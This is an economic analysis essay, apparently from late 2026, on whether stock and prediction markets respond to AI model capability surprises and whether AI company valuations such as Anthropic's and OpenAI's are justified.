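| Model | Released | Expected | Measured | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 151.9 | 153.1 | +1.2 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 153.9 | 155.1 | +1.1 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 157.2 | 156.2 | −1.0 |
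| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | 157.3 | 158.6 | +1.3 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | 160.4 | 161.7 | +1.3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 163.5 | 162.5 | −1.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July 2026 | 163.6 | 161.1 | −2.6 |

GPT-5.6 Sol is in the table because it set no record. A test restricted to record holders would leave out most of the disappointments.

The surprises for the six record holders are all between 1 and 1.3 points in size, while the 90% interval around each measured score is about four to six points wide. Much of the calculated surprise may therefore be measurement error, which gives investors no reason to react.

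ECI scores also change after a model's release. When FutureSearch, a forecasting company, was forecasting the ECI of Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro before its release, it recorded Claude Fable 5 at 161 and GPT-5.5 Pro at 159. With those figures, Fable 5's surprise is +0.2 instead of −1.0. Forecasts made before a release are probably a better measure of expectations than a trend line because they can reflect leaks and delays, but using them would require a forecast for every model.

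### GPT-6.2 Astra, worked through

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, eight days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record score of 174. The trend adds 0.3 points in eight days, so the expected score was 174.3. Astra scored about 174, so the surprise was about −0.3, which is effectively zero.

OpenAI has no listed shares, so the closest available test is the share price of a supplier, Nvidia. According to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks fall for 4th straight day as AI sell-off deepens* (2026), Nvidia fell 0.44% that day and the S&P 500 fell 1.03%. With the beta of 1.8 used earlier, Nvidia should have fallen 1.9%, so its abnormal return was about +1.4%, which is within normal daily variation. This fits the theory, which predicts no reaction when there is no surprise. It would also fit if investors had been looking only at Nvidia's results, due that evening.

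The size of the surprise depends on the baseline. It is almost +6 against Epoch AI's long-run trend line of about 168.2, and +5 against OpenAI's own previous best of 169, before allowing for any trend. For chip demand, the last record seems the right comparison, because investors already knew that somebody had a model this good. For OpenAI's chances against Anthropic, the news was that OpenAI had caught up.

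Shares in the software companies Salesforce and ServiceNow fell 9.45% and 6.51% on the same day, far more than the market. One possible reason is Astra's lower cost, which the ECI doesn't measure. A model that does the same work for a third of the money has a surprise of zero on this test but could still worry a software company. However, Xinhua gives no cause for the falls, and AI shares had already been dropping for days.

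Fable 5.2 is the largest recent surprise, at six points above the trend line. Based on closing prices, Nvidia's shares fell about 7% in the three trading days from the model's release on 9 November. This doesn't show that better models hurt Nvidia, because the revelations about Megaspeed were spreading over the same days.

### How strong a link to expect

Even an easily measured surprise explains little of how share prices move. Companies report earnings in dollars and analysts forecast them in the same units, but the gap between the two accounts for only about 5% of same-day share-price moves, according to Chicago Booth's *How AI Is Helping to Explain Stock-Price Moves*. Language models that process the wider announcement can account for 20%.

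If ECI surprises explained market reactions as well as earnings surprises do, a researcher would need about 155 releases for an 80% chance of detecting the link. At ten major releases a year, roughly the pace in Andrews and Farboodi's sample, that would take about 15 years. Whether market reactions are proportional to measured progress is therefore nearly untestable with present data, and a test that found no link would be weak evidence against one.

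Published studies have used cruder measures. For example, Andrews and Farboodi used a Metaculus split, Björkegren used user ratings (which made no clear difference), and Borri and colleagues separated frontier releases from others.

The nearest thing to a direct comparison of benchmark records with share returns is an anonymous web analysis, *Do Benchmark Breakthroughs Actually Matter?* (2026). It counts 392 occasions between February 2023 and March 2026 on which a model set a new high on one of 46 benchmarks, then measures abnormal returns from two trading days before to ten after. Its headline finding is that markets don't care. Its own results table disagrees, since it marks the average return as statistically significant for every company shown:

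| Company | Records | Average abnormal return |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (using Microsoft's shares) | 169 | −1.3% |
| Google | 64 | +2.4% |
| Meta | 6 | +11.3% |
| Microsoft | 4 | −2.0% |

Neither the headline nor the table is very reliable. A strong model sets records on many benchmarks at once, and the analysis counts each record as a separate event. The four Microsoft records have identical returns, presumably because they come from one release. If OpenAI's 169 records came from, say, 25 releases, its t-statistic would shrink from −3.7 to about −1.4, which is not significant. Microsoft is also a poor proxy for OpenAI, and new records are unsurprising when scores are already trending upward.

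Customer behavior is the more interesting lead in the analysis. Anthropic's share of traffic on OpenRouter was on average 49% higher in the four weeks after it set records than in the eight weeks before. Some of that increase would have happened anyway, because its share was already growing. Still, customers may respond to progress more readily than investors, since they can test a new model the day it comes out and don't need to predict its effect on profits.

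### Large mathematical news on a terrible day for shares

The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, was the most famous open problem in mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof found with Claude. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the community around the Lean proof checker has verified it.

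Few people had expected a solution so soon. The Metaculus forecast was in the 2040s in July and near 2035 just before the announcement. Mowshowitz cautions that many forecasters don't update their forecasts, so the true expectation was probably somewhat earlier. One hint came in August, when Anthropic published a new result by Claude on the zeta function, the object at the centre of the hypothesis. Claude had been asked to tackle the hypothesis itself.

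The proof is therefore a far bigger technical surprise than anything in the ECI table. *U.S. stocks plunge as AI rout deepens* (Xinhua, 2026) and *뉴욕증시, 나스닥 5.3% 폭락...기술주 매도세 극심* (이, 2026) report how shares closed that day.

| | Change on 20 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −3.7% |
| Technology companies in the S&P 500 | −7.1% |
| Anthropic | −8.5% |
| US-listed chip companies | −10.7% |
| CoreWeave | −12.0% |
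| AMD | −13.3% |
| Nvidia | −14.0% |

Nvidia fell after reports that the US Securities and Exchange Commission was examining its accounts, not because of the proof, and the sell-off in AI stocks was already two weeks old. Associated Press' *A brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* (2026) describes heavy losses on 5 November among companies tied to building data centers.

It is unclear whether the proof helped Anthropic's shares at all. On their second day of trading, they did slightly worse than those of technology companies and better than those of chip makers, but nobody could yet estimate their normal behaviour. A lift of 3%, worth about $50 billion, could easily have gone undetected. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic stock teeters close to IPO price in second day of trading* that the shares hovered around $86 during the day, and they closed at $88.91. We cannot link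 that small recovery to the proof without knowing the hour it was announced.

A longer window also gives no evidence that investors were impressed. By the following Wednesday, Anthropic's stock had fallen another 7%, while the S&P 500 had gained about 4%, mostly because Jensen Huang returned to Nvidia. *Anthropic Stock Slumps Below IPO Price* (Tangermann, 2026) cites analysts who blamed the fall on fears of a slowdown in data-center construction and an offer price that had been too high. It also notes that Huang supports open-weight models, which compete with Anthropic's. His return may therefore have been bad news for Anthropic even though it lifted the market.

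Anthropic's market value was about $1.74 trillion the evening before. For the proof to justify a rise of even 1%, investors would have had to expect an extra $1.4 billion of profit a year, indefinitely, at the 8% discount rate used earlier. Nobody pays that much for theorems about primes, so the commercial case has to rest on what the proof implies about other work. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks the methods should generalise to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", including AI research. An investor who believed that should have revised many forecasts at once, including some downwards.

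Mowshowitz titles his section on the shares "The Market Does Not Care". He may be right, but the prices aren't enough to establish it, because they are equally consistent with investors who cared a little and were much more worried about something else.

The autumn's other mathematical results are no easier to interpret. Alpöge's account of the advances behind the proof begins with an OpenAI announcement on 6 October, the day shares in Nvidia, the leading AI chip maker, reached their record high. By 20 November the shares had fallen about 48%. AI mathematics advanced extraordinarily fast over those six weeks, but there is no good reason to think that this caused the fall.

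On 24 November OpenAI published a proof about the fewest operations needed to multiply very large matrices. Matrix multiplication is most of what AI chips such as Nvidia's do, but such results describe what happens as matrices grow without limit, and the methods behind them usually bring no benefit at the sizes real chips handle. Nvidia's shares fell about 9% over the rest of that week, after jumping 31.5% on the Monday. Profit-taking is a simpler explanation for the fall than the proof.

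Share prices did seem to respond to news about mathematics in early December, after the NSA warned about encryption, which gave people a reason to buy a product.

### Betting on the ranking itself

On Polymarket and Kalshi, people trade contracts on which company will have the best AI model at the end of a month. A contract on Google pays $1 if a Google model then tops a named public leaderboard, and nothing otherwise. If it trades at 60 cents, traders put the chance at about 60%. To price the contract, they don't have to guess how much money the model will earn or what discount rate to use.

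The leaderboard has usually been LMArena's, where users compare two anonymous answers and vote for the one they prefer. The votes measure popularity in short conversations, which is not quite the same as ability, and the detailed rules of a contract can decide its outcome. Before OpenAI presented GPT-5 in August 2025, traders on Polymarket gave the company roughly a 75% chance of leading at the end of the month. During the presentation, that fell below 25% and Google became the favourite. GPT-5 entered the standard leaderboard in first place, but the contract used a version without the usual correction for the style of answers, and Google's model stayed ahead on that version.

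Traders reacted within the hour, much faster than stock-market investors did to R1, but their earlier price was a poor forecast. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, squares the gap between the forecast and the result, so lower is better. A 75% forecast of something that doesn't happen scores 0.56, while always forecasting 50% scores 0.25.

A single wrong forecast doesn't show that a market is unreliable, because a quarter of contracts priced at 75 cents should fail even if the prices are accurate. To distinguish a true success rate of 60% from the 75% implied by the price with reasonable confidence, a researcher would need about 70 such contracts, or six years of them at one a month. Nobody appears to have published such a study for model rankings. Even if the favourites usually won, that would be weak evidence of forecasting skill, because the current leader often keeps its place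 until the end of the month and anyone could do well by picking it.

Prices for rarer events look worse. P versus NP is the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. In the week of the Riemann announcement, the price of a contract on someone settling it before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50%. Mowshowitz thinks the old price was too low and the new one an overreaction. In the same market, the odds of a verified answer within 37 days were 16%, which he also considers too high, and the odds for 2029 and later seemed to him too low to make sense.

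### Progress without profit

Even investors who perfectly forecast what a model will be able to do could misjudge the value of its developer's shares, because profit depends on the developer's lead over its competitors. Suppose a model does a task that is worth $10 to a customer and costs the developer $2. With no competitor, the developer can charge almost $10. If a rival offers an equally good model at the same cost, competition pushes the price towards $2, and customers gain up to $8.

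Now Halden improves its model so that each task is worth $13 to customers, while the rival's version is still worth $10. Halden can charge up to $5, since a customer would otherwise buy from the rival at $2 and give up $3 of quality. It earns $3 a task for as long as the lead lasts. When the rival catches up, the price falls back to $2 and customers get the whole benefit of the improvement. Halden's profit returns to zero, even though its measured progress is unchanged.

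Leads at the frontier are short. GPT-6.2 Astra matched Fable 5.2's record after eight days. A developer can also undercut its own models. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 as cheaper to run than Claude Fable 5 and better at many tasks. Opus 5 came out 45 days after Fable 5 and scored within a point of it on the ECI.

*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) approaches the same problem by treating models as capital that loses value as better ones arrive. It assembles prices, benchmark scores and release dates for 785 model versions from 64 developers. A model's weights don't wear out, so its ability stays the same, but the amount people will pay for it falls. A new release can therefore be good news for its developer while shortening the time over which every model already on sale, including the developer's own, earns money.

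Competition rarely works as completely as in the example. Customers may stay with a familiar supplier, and a developer with spare chips can sell when a developer with a better model has run out. Where chips are scarce, chipmakers may get part of the gain that would otherwise go to customers. Even so, the argument is enough to rule out a fixed link between the ECI and share prices. A six-point surprise could be worth a great deal to a developer whose competitors are a year behind, but almost nothing if they are only a week behind.

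### Informed investors or good stories

The best evidence that investors are well informed is that they distinguish between investments. After R1's release, they sold chip makers and bought Meta. In December, they bought security companies while bitcoin fell. Investors acting only on fear of AI, or excitement about it, wouldn't have made those distinctions.

The case against them is mostly about timing and explanation, as with the delayed reaction to R1. In Chen's study of Chinese companies, the gains for those developing AI internally didn't last. More generally, share prices tend to keep moving in the same direction for a day or two after news, especially after bad news and at smaller companies, which suggests that some investors read it late.

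Financial journalism may overstate how much investors respond to new models. On 30 November, 金融界's *谷歌-A盘前涨1.74% 连发“王炸”大模型* (2026) reported a 1.74% premarket rise in Alphabet's shares alongside Google's release of four Gemini 4 models in about 50 days. But the newest model had already been out for 12 days, and the Nasdaq Composite also rose 1.45% on 30 November. For one of the four, Gemini 4 Carbon, it isn't clear which day to test for a market reaction. Selected users had access on 28 October, and dpa-AFX's *Alphabet Rolls Out Gemini 4 Carbon For Complex AI Tasks* (2026) reported the wider release about two weeks later.

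Knowing more than other investors doesn't always help, either. Alpöge's timeline ends on 16 November, three days before Anthropic's shares began trading. An outsider who had worked out that a proof was coming, and bought at the first day's close of $97.17, would have lost 15% by 25 November despite correctly predicting the greatest mathematical result in decades. Someone who foresaw the whole autumn of AI mathematics on 6 October and bought Nvidia would have done much worse. Investors can offset some of the market's movement by buying one company's shares and shorting another's, but this adds costs, and newly listed shares can be hard to borrow.

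People who understand the technology may therefore find it too risky to trade on what they know, so prices don't reflect their knowledge. This explanation for weak reactions and the effect of competition both seem more convincing than ignorance, at least for large companies that thousands of analysts follow. Ignorance is more plausible where the evidence is technical and nobody has yet worked out what it means for sales, as with DeepSeek's training costs in December 2024.

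## Whether valuations are justified, and how they pay for the next models

A market can react sensibly to every piece of news and still misprice a whole industry. Suppose a share is worth $100 but trades at $200. A new model makes the company 5% more valuable, and the price rises to $210. An event study would show a 5% abnormal return, which is the right reaction, but the share would still cost twice what it is worth. Evidence of how share prices react to announcements is therefore little help in judging whether AI companies as a group are overpriced or underpriced.

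Hindsight isn't a reliable guide to whether a valuation was justified. If a company has a one-in-five chance of being worth $10 trillion and is otherwise worth nothing, $2 trillion is a fair price (ignoring discounting and the cost of risk). But four times out of five, its buyers would lose everything and people would call the valuation a bubble.

### What a trillion-dollar company has to earn

Suppose a company is worth $1 trillion today but reinvests everything it earns for five years. From the sixth year it pays all its profit to shareholders, and that profit grows at a constant rate g forever. With a discount rate of r, the present-value formula gives

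profit needed in year six = $1 trillion × (1 + r)^5 × (r − g)

| Discount rate | Profit grows 1% a year | 3% a year | 5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | $103 billion | $73 billion | $44 billion |
| 10% | $145 billion | $113 billion | $81 billion |
| 15% | $282 billion | $241 billion | $201 billion |

Most of these cases require a company at least as profitable as Alphabet, which earned about $100 billion in 2024. The required profit varies more than sixfold across the table, and nobody can observe either rate directly, so two investors who agree about everything AI will do in the next five years could still disagree widely about the price.

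The company's value also depends on when profits arrive. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, has warned of the danger if they arrive late, according to EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026). At a 10% discount rate, a three-year delay cuts the company's value by 25%. Interest rates are a more immediate concern. Some US central bankers floated a half-point rise for December, according to Central Banking's *ECB and FOMC highlight financial stability risks from AI bubble* (2026). If r rose permanently from 8% to 8.5%, with g at 3%, the company would lose 11% of its value, but a single half-point rise in short-term rates would normally move long-term discount rates by much less than half a point.

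Anthropic was worth about $2.17 trillion on 3 December, counting 18 billion shares. With r at 10% and g at 3%, it would need a profit of about $245 billion in 2032. At a 30% profit margin, that would take revenue of about $815 billion. Sacra estimates that its annualised revenue was $80 billion at the end of October 2026, so revenue would have to grow tenfold, or about 50% a year. The share count is uncertain. *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* (Tangermann, 2026) put the first-day value at over $1.3 trillion, which implies about 13 billion shares and would lower the required profit by a quarter.

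### The case for current prices

Anthropic's revenue grew 47% in the third quarter of 2026 alone, so growth of 50% a year is less implausible than it sounds for a company this large. Revenue reached $17.0 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Customers who were already paying Anthropic a year earlier now spend about nine times as much.

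Anthropic's valuation has also risen no faster than its revenue. Both grew almost sixfold between February and early December 2026, so the valuation stayed at about 27 times annualised revenue. At the listing price of $83, the ratio was 19.

Anthropic is much closer to making a profit than its net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026 suggests. *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) attributes $72.4 billion of that loss to an accounting charge on convertible notes, which are loans that lenders can exchange for shares. The notes became more valuable as the company did, and accounting rules record that increase as a loss. Anthropic's operations brought in $3.9 billion of cash over the same six months.

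Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the second. Without a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations, it would have made a profit of about $1.4 billion. Its expenses also included the $5 billion of short-term compute described earlier, which it could replace with cheaper long-term contracts.

The pace of technical progress also supports the case. If models keep completing longer tasks, customers can pay for work that today's models can't finish. But a higher valuation also requires developers to keep some of the gains, and competition may prevent that. So far the pressure on Anthropic's prices looks modest. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026), price cuts on new models and contractual discounts took about $600 million off the company's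 third-quarter revenue growth, but revenue still rose by $5.4 billion.

### The case for a bubble

Such growth can stop quickly, as OpenAI shows. Its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20% below its internal target, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). The report attributes this partly to the poor reception of GPT-6.2. Yet GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly matched the record ECI score, so a model can match the best on benchmarks and still disappoint paying customers.

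Two months is a short time, and OpenAI's revenue had grown 50% between the second and third quarters. OpenAI says it is "rapidly growing" and that annualised revenue from business customers doubled in the third quarter. But a long pause in growth would make its valuation hard to justify. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Trails Its Own Q4 Revenue Target by 20% as GPT-6.2 Stumbles* that OpenAI is trying to raise $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, after cutting both figures. On the assumptions used for Anthropic, OpenAI's revenue would have to grow about 50% a year until 2032 to justify that valuation. If revenue stayed flat for the first year, it would have to grow more than 60% a year after that.

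Annualised revenue is also an informal measure. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, explains that OpenAI adds its subscription income to a projection of customers' usage over a year. *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that AI shares fell in October on news that the figure was much lower than investors had believed. Axios reported that the earlier figure of $70 billion had included the full value of sales through partners, as Anthropic's figure does. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through cloud marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so comparing its $80 billion with OpenAI's $50 billion exaggerates its lead.

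OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion in 2025, according to leaked accounts described by capefearadvisors in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Landymore puts its operating loss last quarter at $13.5 billion, and Forlini reports that it expects to burn $45 billion of cash this year.

Anthropic has weaknesses too. Dina (2026) notes in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* that the company's growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. About 79% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who pay for what they use, and they can leave quickly. Compute and infrastructure took 58% of its third-quarter revenue, so it is still far from a 30% profit margin.

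Companies increasingly borrow to build data centers. The Bank of England estimates that the largest technology companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The Bank had earlier pointed to about $450 billion of AI debt issued this year, a figure that presumably covers more kinds of borrower, as Dina (2026) reports in *‘Not everybody always wins’*. The building boom has pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they spend more on their operations and new assets than they collect from customers, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). The European Central Bank has compared the boom with the dotcom bubble, according to Euronews' *ECB draws parallels between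 AI boom and dotcom bubble* (2026).

Debt makes disappointing returns more dangerous, because a company can make its shareholders wait but has to pay its lenders on time. The Bank of England calls the financing of data centers complex, circular and opaque, according to CFi.CN's *英国央行警示AI借贷激增加剧全球金融风险* (2026).

"Circular" means that suppliers fund their own customers. If a cloud company invests $10 billion in a developer, and the developer spends the money on the company's services, the company reports $10 billion of sales even though no outside customer has paid for AI. The developer does use the chips, and the investment may turn out well. But if the developer fails, the supplier loses both its investment and a customer. Amazon owns nearly 15% of Anthropic and Google about 14%, and Anthropic has committed to spend about $121 billion on Google's cloud.

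Judged by whether outside customers could have paid each company's bills, the worry about circular financing is much better founded for OpenAI than for Anthropic. Anthropic's revenue was $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, more than enough to cover the roughly $19 billion it spent on compute and infrastructure. OpenAI's 2025 revenue covered less than 40% of its costs, and it paid close to half of those costs to Microsoft, a major investor in the company.

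### The growth that the spending implies

*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) uses capital spending to estimate how productive AI would have to be for that spending to break even.

They start with the five largest spenders: Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. In 2022 these companies spent $155 billion. If a quarter of their equipment wears out each year, that was enough to maintain a stock worth $620 billion. From 2024 to 2027 they will have spent a projected $2,452 billion. In the model, the companies enlarge their stock by a factor x in the first year and then replace what wears out for three more:

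155 + 620 × (x − 1) + 3 × 155 × x = 2,452

This gives x = 2.7. In the model, the best amount of equipment is proportional to productivity, so managers must believe that the AI sector has become 2.7 times as productive.

Wachter and Wachter then assume a 50% chance of another increase of the same size in 2029, and again in 2030.

| Further increases | Probability | Extra US output by 2030 | AI's share of the economy |
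|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 5% | 8% |
| One | 50% | 20% | 19% |
| Two | 25% | 58% | 39% |

The probability-weighted average of the extra output is about 26%. Even the lowest figure is far above economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate, which Wachter and Wachter cite, that AI will raise productivity by about 0.7% over ten years.

Only the first row depends mainly on investment data. The other rows follow from the assumed 50% chances, which Wachter and Wachter chose to represent maximum uncertainty. The spending figure is partly a forecast, since no company had given formal guidance for 2027. If 2027 spending matched 2026 spending, x would be 2.4.

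The calculation shows what managers believe, and they could be wrong. Wachter and Wachter point to the late 1990s, when companies laid far more fibre-optic cable than customers needed. Companies may also be building for market shares that add up to more than the whole market. Wachter and Wachter say in their slides that the investment will be "the largest capital misallocation in history" if the productivity gains don't arrive.

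Wachter and Wachter's study can't show that share prices are justified, because it uses those prices as an input. To estimate growth after 2030, they take the S&P 500's dividend yield of about 1% and a discount rate of 8%, and infer that dividends will grow 7% a year. If shares are too expensive, that growth rate is too high.

Faster growth doesn't necessarily make shares more valuable either. In the model, uncertainty about AI raises the return investors require from shares by up to 3.5 percentage points. If r rose from 8% to 11.5% and g stayed at 3%, the trillion-dollar company above would have to earn 70% more profit to justify its valuation.

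### How a high share price buys compute

A high valuation lets a company raise money by selling a smaller part of itself. Anthropic's November listing raised $81.3 billion from the sale of 980 million shares, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic valued at US$1.5 trillion as IPO raises record US$81 billion* (2026). Those shares were about 5% of the company, whereas at February's valuation of $380 billion it would have had to sell 21% to raise the same amount. If Anthropic kept to the plan in its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) to sell 97% of the shares itself, nearly all the money went to the company rather than to early investors. A private sale of shares brought in another $26 billion.

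The previous record was SpaceX's listing in June 2026, which raised $75 billion. Some of that money may also pay for compute at xAI, which SpaceX owns. Inter Capital puts Anthropic's rent for xAI's data centers at $1.25 billion a month.

When Anthropic (2026) raised $65 billion in May, it said it would use part of the money to "expand compute to meet growing demand for Claude". Anthropic attributes its revenue growth to new models and products, which fits the cycle described earlier, in which successful models attract money for more compute. A high valuation can therefore help a company achieve the growth that would justify it.

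So far, investors' money has paid for little of Anthropic's compute. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that by late October the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. Customers had covered most of the bills. The cash matters mainly because it lets Anthropic sign contracts that its current revenue couldn't support. Its commitments total $895.4 billion, of which about $447.5 billion falls due by the end of 2030. That averages $105 billion a year, more than its current annualised revenue.

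A poorly received model can also make it harder to fund the next one. GPT-6.2 disappointed customers, OpenAI's revenue stalled, and the company is struggling to raise money for its next models. The model's reception doesn't fully explain this, because OpenAI had also been making heavy losses and investors had other reasons to hesitate.

### If prices fell and stayed low

If AI share prices halved and didn't recover, developers would have to sell twice as large a stake to raise the same money, and OpenAI might have to postpone the listing it plans for 2027. Lenders would charge more, especially to data-center companies that depend on one or two unprofitable customers. Shares in CoreWeave were down 12% on 4 December, after the report about OpenAI's revenue.

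Construction wouldn't stop at once. Anthropic can cancel, or has yet to trigger, about $214 billion of its commitments, but that leaves more than $680 billion. Some of its contracts require payment even for capacity it doesn't use. Data centers already under construction would probably open, though their owners could delay buying the chips. Sites where construction hadn't started would be cancelled first. Given the delays described earlier, a fall in 2027 would mainly reduce the compute available for models released around 2029 or 2030.

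The chips already in service would keep working and would probably become cheaper to rent. A developer with cash could then train more cheaply than it can today. The table shows which developers would have the cash to do this.

| Developer | Source of money | If prices stayed low |
|---|---|---|
| Google and Meta | Profits, mainly from advertising | Could keep spending, but not at the 2026 rate without borrowing |
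| Anthropic | Revenue that roughly covers its costs, and more than $200 billion in cash | Could pay for its current compute, but needs growth to meet its commitments |
| xAI | SpaceX's other businesses, its listing and Anthropic's rent | Exposed to Anthropic, since either side can end the rental on 90 days' notice |
| OpenAI | Investors and about $130 billion on its balance sheet | Could last almost three years at its current rate of cash burn |

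Google and Meta are the only developers here that could pay for frontier training from established profits. Anthropic could do the same if its margins improved, but a fall in share prices caused by weak demand for AI would hurt its revenue as well. A fall caused by higher interest rates would hurt Anthropic much less, and might help it if weaker rivals had to give up their chips.
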